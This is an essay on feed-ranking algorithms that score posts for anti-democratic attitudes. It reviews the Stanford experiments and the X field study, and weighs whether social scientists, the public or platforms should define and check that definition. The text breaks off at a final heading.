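# Whose democratic values should a feed-ranking algorithm encode, and who should check the definition?

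## How a feed-ranking objective comes to contain a definition of democracy

A social media feed is a list of posts that software orders for a particular user. To order them, the software needs a rule for what counts as a better post. Engineers call this rule the ranking objective, or objective function. It is a formula that scores each candidate post, and posts with higher scores appear higher up. On most large services, the score is mainly a forecast of engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking.

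Since 2023 a group of researchers centred on Stanford University has proposed adding another kind of number, an estimate of how far a post harms or serves a social value. They call such a ranking objective a societal objective function, and their worked example concerns democracy. An operator, the company or body that runs a ranking system, could use this function to apply somebody's definition of what is democratic to millions of people at once. People disagree about whose definition that should be and who should check it.

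### What feeds rank by now

X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusually detailed description of a live ranking objective. It released the ranking code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to the code's documentation (X, 2026), a neural network predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, such as liking it, replying, pausing over it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X also writes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and lets the network learn what is relevant to each user, but someone still has to set the weights.

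Twitter published an earlier set of weights in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study that reuses them, lists 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. He added that Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it had to adjust them often.

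Operators have good commercial reasons to rank by engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the evidence, following a workshop with participants from seven platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Engagement is also easy to measure, because users click often but rarely answer surveys.

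Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores as well as engagement. YouTube, for example, predicts whether a video is "authoritative". In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. So operators were making judgements about political content well before anyone proposed a societal objective function.

Bernstein, Christin and colleagues argue in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that every feed algorithm embeds values, at present mostly individual ones such as personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from participants' own feeds, and found that the feeds prioritized individualistic values. When participants chose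 the values they wanted, the new order of posts did not correlate with the engagement order.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that engagement ranking is neutral, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of objective are alike in every respect. A societal objective function contains a definition of democracy, while an engagement objective may only affect democratic life, perhaps for the worse, without defining it. In Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), Michelle Lam, who led the democracy study jointly with Chenyan Jia, describes the values in today's feeds as often implicit, and her team counts making them explicit as a gain. It is a gain, since critics can read an explicit definition and object to it, but it also means the operator has a definition to defend.

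### From a survey scale to a ranking score

Bernstein and colleagues describe a four-step method: choose a social science construct that measures the value, turn it into an automated model, test the model against human ratings, and put it into the ranking. A construct is a concept, such as an attitude, that researchers can't observe directly and so measure through indicators such as survey answers.

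In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues applied the recipe to democracy. Their construct was anti-democratic attitudes, a group of eight variables that Jan Voelkel and colleagues had measured in a survey experiment with 32,059 participants. The variables range from support for partisan violence to partisan animosity (dislike of the opposing party's supporters).

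Because a survey asks people about their own attitudes and a post has none, the team changed the question to how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. Two team members wrote a codebook, a set of rules for assigning scores, and rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each variable. The team then turned the codebook into prompts for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, and compared the model's ratings with the human ones on 200 held-back posts. The two sets of total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. The prompts and the rule for adding up the eight ratings make up what the team calls the democratic attitude model.

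The last step is mathematically easy. Platforms already weight and combine many predictions, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, so one more component fits into the existing machinery. In its simplest form the combined objective would look like this:

score = E − λ · Σ w_k · r_k

Here E is the predicted engagement of a post, r_k is its rating on variable k, and w_k is the weight of that variable. The sum runs over all the variables on the list. The operator chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the value counts, in units of engagement. The feed ranks by engagement alone when λ = 0.

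These settings can change which of two posts ranks first. Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 10 and ratings that add up to 20, while post B has an engagement of 7 and ratings that add up to 10. Higher ratings lower a post's score, and every weight equals 1. A leads by 3 on engagement, but its ratings total is 10 higher, so A ranks first if λ is below 0.3 and B ranks first if λ is above it. The operator sets λ at 0.4, which puts B first. Then someone argues that two of the eight variables don't belong in a definition of democracy. If A had the maximum rating of 3 on both and B the minimum of 1, removing them cuts the gap in ratings from 10 to 6 and puts A first again, even though the posts and people's opinions of them are unchanged.

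The experiments on anti-democratic attitudes did not test this kind of trade-off. In their downranking feed, which moved posts lower without removing them, Jia and colleagues sorted posts by the rating alone, which amounts to a λ so large that E stops mattering. In two other feeds they kept the engagement order and either blurred the flagged posts behind a warning or replaced them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 1,256 users of X. The experiment moved a political post down or up if a language model found at least four of the eight factors in it, whatever the post's predicted engagement. An operator that sells advertising would probably give the rating less weight, and these experiments don't show what effect that would have.

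Bernstein and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, recount that Facebook dropped an effort to downrank posts that its users considered "bad for the world" because the change made people use Facebook less. In effect, the company made a decision about λ on its own.

### Who made each choice

Each term after E in the formula requires a decision that can't be derived from the data. The decisions in the published work were as follows.

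| Choice | What the original work did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The list of variables | Used all eight variables from the survey experiment | Voelkel and colleagues assembled the list; Jia and colleagues adopted it |
| The ratings r_k | Scored posts from 1 to 3 under a new codebook, which GPT-4 then applied | Two members of the research team |
| The weights w_k | Added up the eight ratings, so that each counts equally | Jia and colleagues |
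| The cut-off for moving a post | Required at least four of the eight factors | Piccardi and colleagues |
| The price λ | Left it unset | Nobody yet; an operator would have to |

Jia and colleagues chose this list because they wanted a broad construct that specialists had already vetted in a large study. They say that other constructs might matter too and that their version of this one is imperfect. These are sensible reasons for a research team that needs something to test, but they would be weaker for an operator, which has to explain to the people whose posts it ranks why this list governs them.

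Equal weights and round-number cut-offs look like technical defaults, but they can produce an ordering that few people would defend as a principle. The four-factor rule counts factors regardless of how serious each one is. It would move down a post that combined dislike of the other party, reluctance to have friends in it, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and a general distrust of people, but leave in place a post that expressed support for partisan violence and none of the other seven factors. Defaults still have an advantage, because a team that tunes its weights by hand invites the suspicion that it tuned them against one party.

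An operator cannot avoid such judgements by estimating the weights from data. Platforms do try to find the engagement weights that maximise long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues call this a challenging statistical problem without an agreed solution. Even a perfect estimate would only give the best weights for a goal that someone had already picked. The difficulty is greater for λ, because there is no measurement of how many replies a given reduction in support for violence is worth.

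### The right to decide and the willingness to accept

Legitimacy here means the right to make a decision that binds or affects other people, which is different from those people's willingness to accept it. A court may have every right to issue a ruling that most people hate, and a fraudster may run a town whose residents are generally satisfied. Political theorists often call the right normative legitimacy and the acceptance sociological legitimacy.

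The feed experiments provide evidence only about acceptance. Jia and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "the platform tried to manipulate users" or "the platform threatened my freedom of expression". The feeds that downranked or replaced posts did not raise these concerns. The feed with content warnings raised them substantially, even though it used the same ratings and let participants view any blurred post with one click. This is probably because participants could see the warnings but not the other two interventions. Similarly, 74.2% of participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X.

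That figure is useful to the experimenters, because people who don't notice a change are unlikely to adjust their answers to it. But it is very weak evidence of legitimacy, because people who haven't noticed a decision have neither approved it nor had a chance to object. The participants in the field experiment had at least agreed to join a study and installed the software that reordered their feeds, whereas users of a platform that adopted the method might never hear of it.

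Acceptance sometimes bears on legitimacy. On many accounts of political authority, people give someone the right to apply a rule when they know what it says, know they could refuse it, and agree to it anyway. To test for this kind of consent, a researcher would have to show participants the eight variables and their weights and ask whether they agree to a feed that uses them.

### A word that describes and condemns

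Some of the difficulty comes from the word "anti-democratic" in the construct's name. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something, a usage that Bernard Williams made familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Cruel" and "courageous" are thick, while "bad" is thin because it condemns without describing. "Anti-democratic" is thick because people use it both to describe roughly what someone has said or done, for instance that a party should reject the result of an election it lost, and to say that this is wrong.

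An operator that scores posts as anti-democratic is therefore making an accusation against their authors, even if no label appears on screen. Once all eight variables share the name, the accusation covers each of them, including social distrust. The scale defines this as distrust of people in general, which many people would regard as a misfortune or as prudence. Piccardi and colleagues, including Jia and Bernstein, write of "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", which treats the two as separate.

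A more neutral name for the score, such as "hostile political language", would remove the accusation in "anti-democratic", but the operator would then have to give users another reason for ranking such posts lower. Anger at an injustice is also hostile, and Jia and colleagues warn that such anger may be appropriate. The word "anti-democratic" already implies a reason, which makes the word attractive and is also why people will fight over what it covers.

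People have long disagreed about what democracy means. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that disputes over certain concepts can continue indefinitely, supported by argument and evidence that never settle them, and democracy was among his main examples. People use such concepts as praise, and each concept has several parts that people can reasonably rank in different orders. For democracy, he named the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and the continuous participation of citizens in political life. If a governor defies a court, someone who puts majority power first may think the governor is carrying out the voters' will, while someone who thinks democracy depends on courts that can check a majority may see an attack on democracy. The survey scale reflects the second view on one version of this question. When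 respondents agree that governors should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party appointed, the scale counts their agreement as support for undemocratic practices.

Gallie thought that some uses of a contested concept are better than others, and almost no account of democracy accepts violence against voters. His argument does not settle how much of the eight-variable list people would agree on. But it is a reason to doubt that more careful research will produce one correct list and so make it unnecessary to ask who decides.

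Jia and colleagues, who invented the method, write in their discussion of ethics that "our method alone does not determine what values are encoded or who decides". They advise companies to seek continuous feedback from ethicists, researchers, policymakers and community stakeholders, but being consulted does not give these groups a vote. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive should control the choice, and they mention public participation and opt-in feeds as alternatives without settling on either.

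Four answers have serious defenders. The first is that social scientists, who have spent decades measuring attitudes toward democracy, should write the definition. The second is that the public should write it, and the third is that each user should choose their own. The fourth is that a platform company has no standing to decide the matter.

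## The case for taking the definition from social science

Jia, Bernstein and their co-authors argue on practical grounds that an operator will affect political attitudes whether it means to or not, so it should choose the effect openly and use the best available measure. They do not claim that social scientists have a right to govern anyone's feed. They want societal values in ranking to be "both explicit and tuneable". If an operator writes its rule down and attaches a number to it, it can strengthen or weaken the rule, track the results, and notice when someone tries to game it, none of which is possible with a side effect that nobody measures.

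As an example of the alternative, Bernstein and colleagues describe how Facebook changed its ranking to encourage meaningful interactions between friends and ended up spreading misinformation. If the company had scored posts on both values before the launch, it might have seen the conflict. The researchers also doubt that engagement reveals what users value. In research they cite, Americans valued positive emotions over negative ones and mostly posted positive content, but other people's angry, disgusted or fearful posts influenced them more. Ranking posts by engagement can therefore work against users' own values.

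The reason to take the definition from social science is the quality of its tools. Researchers who measure an attitude need different raters to reach the same score, so they write rules precise enough for a stranger to apply. Bernstein and colleagues think these rules are now precise enough for a language model to apply too. If an engineer instead asked a model whether a post is bad for democracy, the answer would depend on what the model associates with that phrase. A published construct has also been tested in studies that an engineer has no time to run. Voelkel and colleagues used the eight variables to compare 25 interventions, and Jia and colleagues would rather build on that work than "re-invent the wheel". Bernstein and colleagues imagine a shared library of such models that any platform could add to its ranking.

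The case for taking the definition from social science is strong when the alternative is leaving it to an engineer with a deadline. But the argument that explicit values are better than hidden ones supports any written definition, including one written by a group of citizens. Only the argument that social scientists test their definitions favours them in particular, and a scale can pass tests of consistency without capturing what democracy is. The experiments mostly address the more practical question of whether ranking by the scale does any good.

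### Feeds built for the laboratory

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues recruited 1,427 people online for their Study 1. Their analysis included 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans, after exclusions for reasons such as failing an attention check. The team randomly assigned participants to seven groups. Six groups read 60 real political Facebook posts on PolitiFeed, a mock social media site the team built, and the seventh saw no feed. Three of the six feeds used the team's own hand ratings to move anti-democratic posts down, replace them, or blur them behind a warning. The other three ranked posts by engagement, listed them newest first, or balanced liberal and conservative sources.

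Everyone then answered a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a person feels towards a group, from 0 to 100 degrees. The team reversed the ratings of the opposing party so that higher numbers meant more partisan animosity. The table compares each group of participants with the one that saw the engagement feed.

| Group | Difference in animosity (degrees) | Cohen's d | p-value |
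|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | −.40 | <.001 |
| Downranking | −4.97 | −.25 | .02 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | −.23 | .02 |
| Remove-and-replace | −4.48 | −.20 | .04 |
| Content warning | −3.21 | −.18 | .10 |
| Ideologically balanced | −0.95 | −.06 | .65 |

Downranking lowered animosity by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call a Cohen's d of this size a small effect. The time people spent on the feed did not change significantly, and Democrats were more satisfied with the downranking feed than with the engagement feed.

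The chronological feed, which contains no definition of democracy, did about as well as the downranking feed. The estimated difference was 0.17 degrees, though the standard error of 2.31 leaves room for a true difference of more than four degrees in either direction. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and suggest that engagement ranking may be the greatest risk, and that their method suits platforms that want to reduce animosity while keeping control over what users see. That is a reason for an operator to prefer the method, but not obviously a reason for users who would be happy with date order.

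People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity, about three degrees below the downranking group, although that gap was not statistically significant. So the results look more like evidence that engagement ranking does harm than that the eight-variable definition helps.

Jia and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the p-values for Study 1 also appear to be uncorrected. A difference of 4.97 with a standard error of 2.11 gives p = .02 before any correction. A full correction for all 21 pairs of groups would leave only two significant differences, both between people who saw no feed and people who saw one. This is a harsh standard for comparisons the team had registered in advance, but the result makes the replication important.

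The replication, Study 3, took place in June 2023 with 558 new participants and three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one moved posts down according to the hand ratings, and one did the same with ratings from GPT-4. Average animosity was 74.8 degrees with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the hand-rated feed and 69.3 with the GPT-4 feed. Both differences from the engagement feed were significant, and here the p-values (.02 and .036) are about what a correction for three comparisons would give. I put more weight on this result than on Study 1's. It suggests that a model can apply the researchers' codebook well enough to reproduce the effect on readers, although its agreement with human raters varied a lot between the eight variables. But Study 3 had no chronological feed, so we can't tell from it whether the definition achieves anything that date order would not.

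Neither study found that any feed increased people's support for democratic practices. In Study 1, the team asked participants whether their own party should close polling stations in areas that support the other side, ignore unfavourable court rulings, prosecute journalists who accuse its politicians without revealing sources, or reject elections that it loses. Agreement did not differ significantly between the groups. Average agreement was already low, at 15.6 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. Jia and colleagues add that earlier work found such views harder than animosity to change with brief interventions, and they did not measure these views again in Study 3. The measured benefit is therefore to feelings about the other party, and whether those feelings affect support for democracy is a separate empirical question.

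In Study 1, the clearest reaction was concern that the content warnings threatened free speech. Compared with the other feeds, the effect was between d = .57 and .77, two to three times the size of the downranking effect on animosity. The team had predicted this concern, partly because earlier research found Republicans more likely to oppose content moderation. The warnings also seemed to reduce animosity much less among Republicans than among Democrats, and Jia and colleagues describe a backfire effect among conservatives. However, their test for party differences across all the feeds was not significant (p = .40), so the evidence for a party difference is only suggestive.

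Readers objected to the one feed that showed them a judgement, which is awkward for an argument that rests on making values explicit. An operator could perhaps avoid the problem by publishing its definition without labelling individual posts. The study did not test this, so it doesn't show how people would react to a definition they had read.

### The experiment on X

A mock site full of political posts is a poor guide to ordinary social media, where politics is a small share of what most people see. The field experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, avoided much of this problem by having 1,256 participants use their own X accounts for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign. Without needing X's cooperation, a browser extension intercepted each batch of posts in the algorithmic "For You" feed, sent it to the researchers' server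 for scoring, and returned it in a new order.

The team ran two experiments side by side. In one, with 727 participants, the treatment group saw flagged posts much lower in the feed. In the other, with 529 participants, the treatment group saw extra flagged posts, taken from the feeds of other participants who supported the same party. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. After three days without intervention, the treatment ran for a week. Compared with the control groups, it cut exposure to flagged posts by 91.2% in the first experiment and raised it by 23.1% in the second.

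The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects are in the expected directions, and the results were similar in short surveys inside the feed, at 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. In those surveys, people with reduced exposure also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale. The change in emotions did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

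Piccardi and colleagues compare the two shifts with the long-term growth of hostility between American partisans, and estimate that they equal about 3 and 3.6 years of that growth. The press release in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* likewise describes changes that would previously have taken at least three years. The comparison covers only the size of the shifts and doesn't show that a week of reranking undid three years of hostility, because the researchers don't know how long the effect lasted.

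Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* includes reactions from two computer scientists who had not worked on the experiment. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo called the work excellent, above all because researchers could now change a live feed without a platform's permission. He cautioned that people who agree to install such an extension may differ from other users, and that any effect on voting remains unclear. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome considered a two-degree shift meaningful by the standards of polarisation research, but warned against generalising its size from the most heated phase of an election and from users whose feeds already contained a lot of politics. Two-thirds of the participants were Democrats, and all of them used X on a computer.

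In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, found little effect on polarization when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Gayo Avello thinks the new experiment directly challenges that result, but Quattrociocchi thinks the two are compatible because changing the general order of a feed is different from targeting hostile posts. Quattrociocchi's reading seems better to me, since the studies tested different interventions.

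If he is right, the definition looks more useful than it did in Study 1, where date order worked equally well. Further evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted political opinion in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The experiment found effects on opinions and did not directly test warmth towards the other party. But together with the Meta study, it suggests that an operator should not count on date order to undo the effects of engagement ranking.

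The evidence for the particular list of eight variables is weaker. The X experiment compared the researchers' definition with X's usual ranking, but not with a definition that an engineer had written quickly, such as "insults a political party", or one that citizens had written. In an exploratory analysis, three of the variables predicted colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and biased evaluation of politicized facts. A shorter list might therefore have had the same effect, but this analysis can't establish that, because several of the variables tend to occur together in the same posts.

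The experiment also shows why it matters who controls the definition. Participants felt warmer towards their opponents when the researchers used the classifier to move flagged posts down, and colder when they used it to move such posts up. Participants mostly did not notice either change. Jia and colleagues accept that bad actors could exploit their method. The more effective the method is, the more an operator needs to justify using it on grounds other than its effectiveness.

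### From knowledge to authority

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that even if social scientists knew better than anyone else which posts make people hostile, and which attitudes endanger democracy, it would not follow that they should be in charge. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistaken inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

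Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide for others, though he doesn't deny that some people make better political decisions. An expert's claim must also be acceptable to a broad range of reasonable people before it can justify power over them. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to proposals to give economists or college graduates extra political power. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best, and Estlund thinks this makes it wrong to expect everyone to accept the groups' authority, even if the doubters are mistaken.

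The objection applies to a feed with little change. A conservative user may suspect that university researchers who study polarization lean towards the other party. If that suspicion is reasonable, even if it is wrong, she doesn't have to accept their definition just because they are experts. The effect sizes from the X experiment would not help much, because she can accept every number and still ask why feeling warmer towards her opponents should count as a democratic improvement that a company may pursue on her behalf.

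The economist Bryan Caplan, whose proposals Estlund was criticising, replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far better answer than "because there are more of us". He adds that the demand for general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point, since majorities also need to justify what they impose. But a weakness in the case for majority rule doesn't supply the premise missing from the case for experts. Estlund says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question is not rhetorical and that there can be legitimate bosses.

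The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a more promising argument, which Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that expertise is not a sufficient reason to hold power over others, but he argues that incompetence is a reason to deny people such power. Applied to feeds, this means that if engineers set the weights without knowing how their choices affect political hostility, as they may do at present, they shouldn't be setting them alone. I think this is the best reply defenders of the social science approach have. It could justify requiring whoever decides to use competent evidence. However, it doesn't establish that social scientists should decide, since an informed group of citizens might also be competent.

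An operator that wants to defer to social science also has to decide which experts to follow. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many competing outlooks, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to follow different ones. Even within this field, Jia and colleagues note, researchers measure affective polarization, the hostility between supporters of rival parties, in different ways.

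How much this matters depends on how much power a feed has. Estlund is concerned with coercion, and a ranking algorithm doesn't order anyone to do anything. Users can close the app, and authors can still post. A private company probably needs less justification to reorder posts than a state needs to imprison someone, but it still needs some, and expertise alone doesn't provide it. "Social scientists tested it" is a good answer to a user who asks how the operator knows that certain posts increase hostility, but it doesn't explain to an author why the operator has the right to treat her post as anti-democratic.

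### Value judgements inside the measure

A compromise in which social scientists supply facts and somebody else supplies values may be hard to carry out, because some scientific claims presuppose value judgements. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls these mixed claims. A claim is mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because someone had to decide what counts as being well.

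On this definition, the result of the X experiment can be stated in two ways. "Moving these posts down raised thermometer ratings by about two degrees" needs no theory of democracy. "Moving anti-democratic posts down improved democratic attitudes" is a mixed claim, and the thermometer readings can't establish it without a judgement about what counts as democratic. An operator that replaces the first statement with the second adds that judgement, which the experiment did not test.

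Alexandrova interprets the philosopher Ernest Nagel as advising researchers to make mixed claims conditional. A researcher would say only that *if* democracy requires these eight things, then the intervention has a certain effect. Alexandrova replies that someone must still choose the condition. Ordinary people disagree about it, and there are too many rival theories to test them all. Scientists also cannot leave the choice to philosophers or democratic bodies at the start of a project, because value judgements recur at every stage, down to small decisions about how to measure. For example, when Jia and colleagues rated posts for partisan animosity, they counted "emotion or exaggeration" as one of two signs of it. Someone who thinks strong emotion belongs in politics might have written a different rule.

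Alexandrova also thinks that scientists learn about values by studying facts. Developmental psychologists came to see secure attachment as central to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. By the same reasoning, someone who has spent years studying how democracies decline may have a better idea than others of which attitudes to worry about. This is the best philosophical support for giving social scientists a real part in writing the definition, rather than only having them measure what others have defined.

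But she warns that researchers may impose a view by building into a measure something that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She describes a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. Both mistakes are easy to make with the term "anti-democratic", because researchers can use a survey scale with that name for years and check only whether its items produce consistent answers.

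Alexandrova proposes three rules for avoiding these dangers, and the published work on feeds follows them unevenly:

- Researchers should unearth the value presuppositions in their methods and measures. Jia and colleagues do well here. They publish their definitions and prompts, so a critic can find the rule about emotion and object to it.
- They should check whether those presuppositions are invariant to disagreements, meaning that the choice holds up whichever of the disputed views one takes. An operator could score the same posts with and without the contested variables and see how far the order changes. If it hardly changes, the dispute matters less in practice.
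- They should consult the relevant parties. In the original study, two members of the research team adapted the scale into a codebook. Jia and colleagues recommend wider consultation to companies that take up the method.

Alexandrova says the point of such rules is to put values under social control, which gives grounds for trust at least to the community that exercised that control. Vetting by other political scientists therefore gives political scientists a reason to trust the scale, but it gives much less reason to a user who had no part in the review and whose objections nobody heard.

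### How far plural values and outside input help

Jia and colleagues say that a feed should balance several values instead of pursuing one, and that participatory processes that start with the public may suit this approach. They also want future research to include marginalized communities. Bernstein and colleagues suggest settling conflicts between values by combining democratic participation with a bill of rights.

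Adding more values reduces the risk that a single contested idea dominates the feed. Jia and colleagues worry that a model will move down posts expressing justified anger about an injustice, and a second value, such as freedom of expression, could move those posts back up. But each new value needs its own definition and weight, so the operator has more decisions to justify, and adding values doesn't settle who makes those decisions.

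Outside input comes closer to an answer, but only if it gives participants more power than consultation does. If they could change or reject the definition, people would have a reason to accept the result that doesn't depend on trusting the experts, which could supply the premise that Estlund says is missing. A bill of rights would also protect authors whom a majority wanted to silence. Bernstein and colleagues don't say who would take part, what participants could overrule, or who would write the bill, and they encourage platforms to take their own stances on which values to include.

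Under their proposal, social scientists therefore have a strong claim to draft definitions, measure how those definitions affect a feed, and warn when a popular idea would backfire. They don't get the final decision, and they generally don't ask for it.

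## The case for having the public write the definition

If social scientists should draft and test a definition but not have the last word, the obvious people to ask are those whose posts and feeds it will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian turn this idea into a method in *Democratising Measurement*.

They start from thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, and see three ways for researchers to handle them. Researchers can drop the evaluation and use the word as a technical term, so that "anti-democratic" would just mean a high total on the eight variables. They can keep the evaluation and defend it themselves, with their own arguments or their discipline's consensus. Or they can leave the value judgement to a legitimate political process that takes account of the people whose lives the research may change.

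Alexandrova and Fabian think each approach has its place. A technical term does little harm in theoretical work far from application, and researchers may settle the value question themselves if their finding holds on any definition. Close to policy, they favour the political process, because somebody will use the measure to change other people's lives. Their example is British research that found mental illness to be the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended therapy as the most cost-effective policy. If a government then makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefit, the choice of measure becomes a form of coercion.

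By this test, Jia and colleagues could reasonably borrow an existing scale for an experiment with volunteers, but an operator that applied the same scale to a live feed would need more than a citation to justify its choice.

### How coproduction works

In Alexandrova and Fabian's method, which they call coproduction, participants share power and responsibility for defining a thick concept and developing its measure. The organisers have to recognise that different groups know different things about the concept, and the finished measure has to meet each group's demands as far as possible.

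Members of the public have lived expertise, scholars know the theories and the statistics, and the people who run services know what happens to a questionnaire once it is in use. On a feed, an election official who has received threats may know better than a political scientist which posts intimidate people. A user whose angry post about the police lost its audience knows something about false alarms, and an engineer knows how authors will game a score. Seema Shah, who leads a team that assesses democracies for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, similarly argues in *Recentring the demos in the measurement of democracy* that measures of democracy should centre on the lived experience of historically marginalised communities.

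The method divides measurement into three stages, which Alexandrova and Fabian take from earlier work by Norman Bradburn, Nancy Cartwright and Jonathan Fuller. In characterisation, the group decides what belongs to the concept, for example whether dislike of the other party counts as anti-democratic. In representation, it connects the concept to numbers, for example by adding up ratings from 1 to 3. In procedures, it writes the rules for producing those numbers in practice. Members of the public usually have most to offer on characterisation and least on representation, but all three groups may contribute at every stage.

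Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to measure whether its clients were "thriving". A first survey drew 1,550 responses from clients, who described what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about it. A working group then gave equal representation to people who had lived through sudden financial hardship, charity staff and academics. Its members conducted 23 interviews with one another across the three groups and agreed on a preliminary theory of thriving. The charity's board commented on the theory, 12 more people who had experienced hardship revised its language in a workshop, and a second survey asked clients to endorse the result. The project paid participants the London living wage for their time.

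The process produced a theory of thriving and some possible questionnaire items, but it had not produced a validated scale by the time Alexandrova and Fabian wrote. This may not matter much for a charity, since Turn2us wanted different measures for different activities. But a ranking algorithm needs numbers, so its operator would have to complete the validation that the Turn2us group had not.

Alexandrova and Fabian also concede that coproduction may not suit measures for a large and diverse population, and few populations are larger or more diverse than the users of a social media platform. They accept that lay participation may somewhat reduce a measure's technical quality. In health research, patients may consider an ability crucial to their quality of life, but statisticians may drop the item about it because its scores have poor statistical properties. They prefer some compromise to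 always siding with the statisticians.

A direct reply, *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, argues that the compromise fails and that aligning a measure with stakeholders' values does not make it politically legitimate. A feed's stakeholders disagree about democracy, so a measure has to follow some of them more closely than others, and the process for deciding whom to follow needs its own justification. Choosing participants by lot is one well-developed attempt to justify that process.

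### Citizens chosen by lot

A mini-public is a group of citizens who deliberate on an issue and then advise or decide. The organisers draw names at random and adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. Participants hear from experts and advocates, question them, talk in small groups and then vote or write recommendations. In the best-known case, 99 Irish citizens spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. In 2018, about two-thirds of voters chose to repeal it.

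A mini-public has two advantages over an opinion poll. Everyone has roughly the same chance of a seat, so no interest group can fill it with its own supporters, and participants have time to learn what a proposal would do before they judge it. Tennison (2025), in *The thick and thin of public involvement*, contrasts "thin" involvement, which collects people's first instincts, with "thick" involvement, which requires them to think. Defining "anti-democratic" seems to need the thick kind, because most people have never had to say whether a governor who ignores a court is worse than a neighbour who refuses to befriend the other side.

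The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises the most serious objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that asking citizens who were not selected to accept the result amounts to asking for blind deference, because they did not hear the evidence or join the discussion. That puts them in much the same position as Estlund's citizen facing an expert. Unlike a university appointment, the lot gave them a chance of being selected, but they still didn't vote for anyone who was. The Irish assembly avoided the problem because it only advised and every voter had a say in the referendum that followed, but feeds have no equivalent of that referendum.

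Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run large exercises of this type, which it calls Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. One in December 2022 covered bullying and harassment in virtual reality, and another in 2023 covered how chatbots should behave. Participants answered the same questions before and after their discussions, so the organisers could see which opinions had changed. Neither forum asked anyone to define democracy or set the weights of a feed, but they suggest that an operator can organise deliberation across many countries and languages at once.

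### Public rules for AI models

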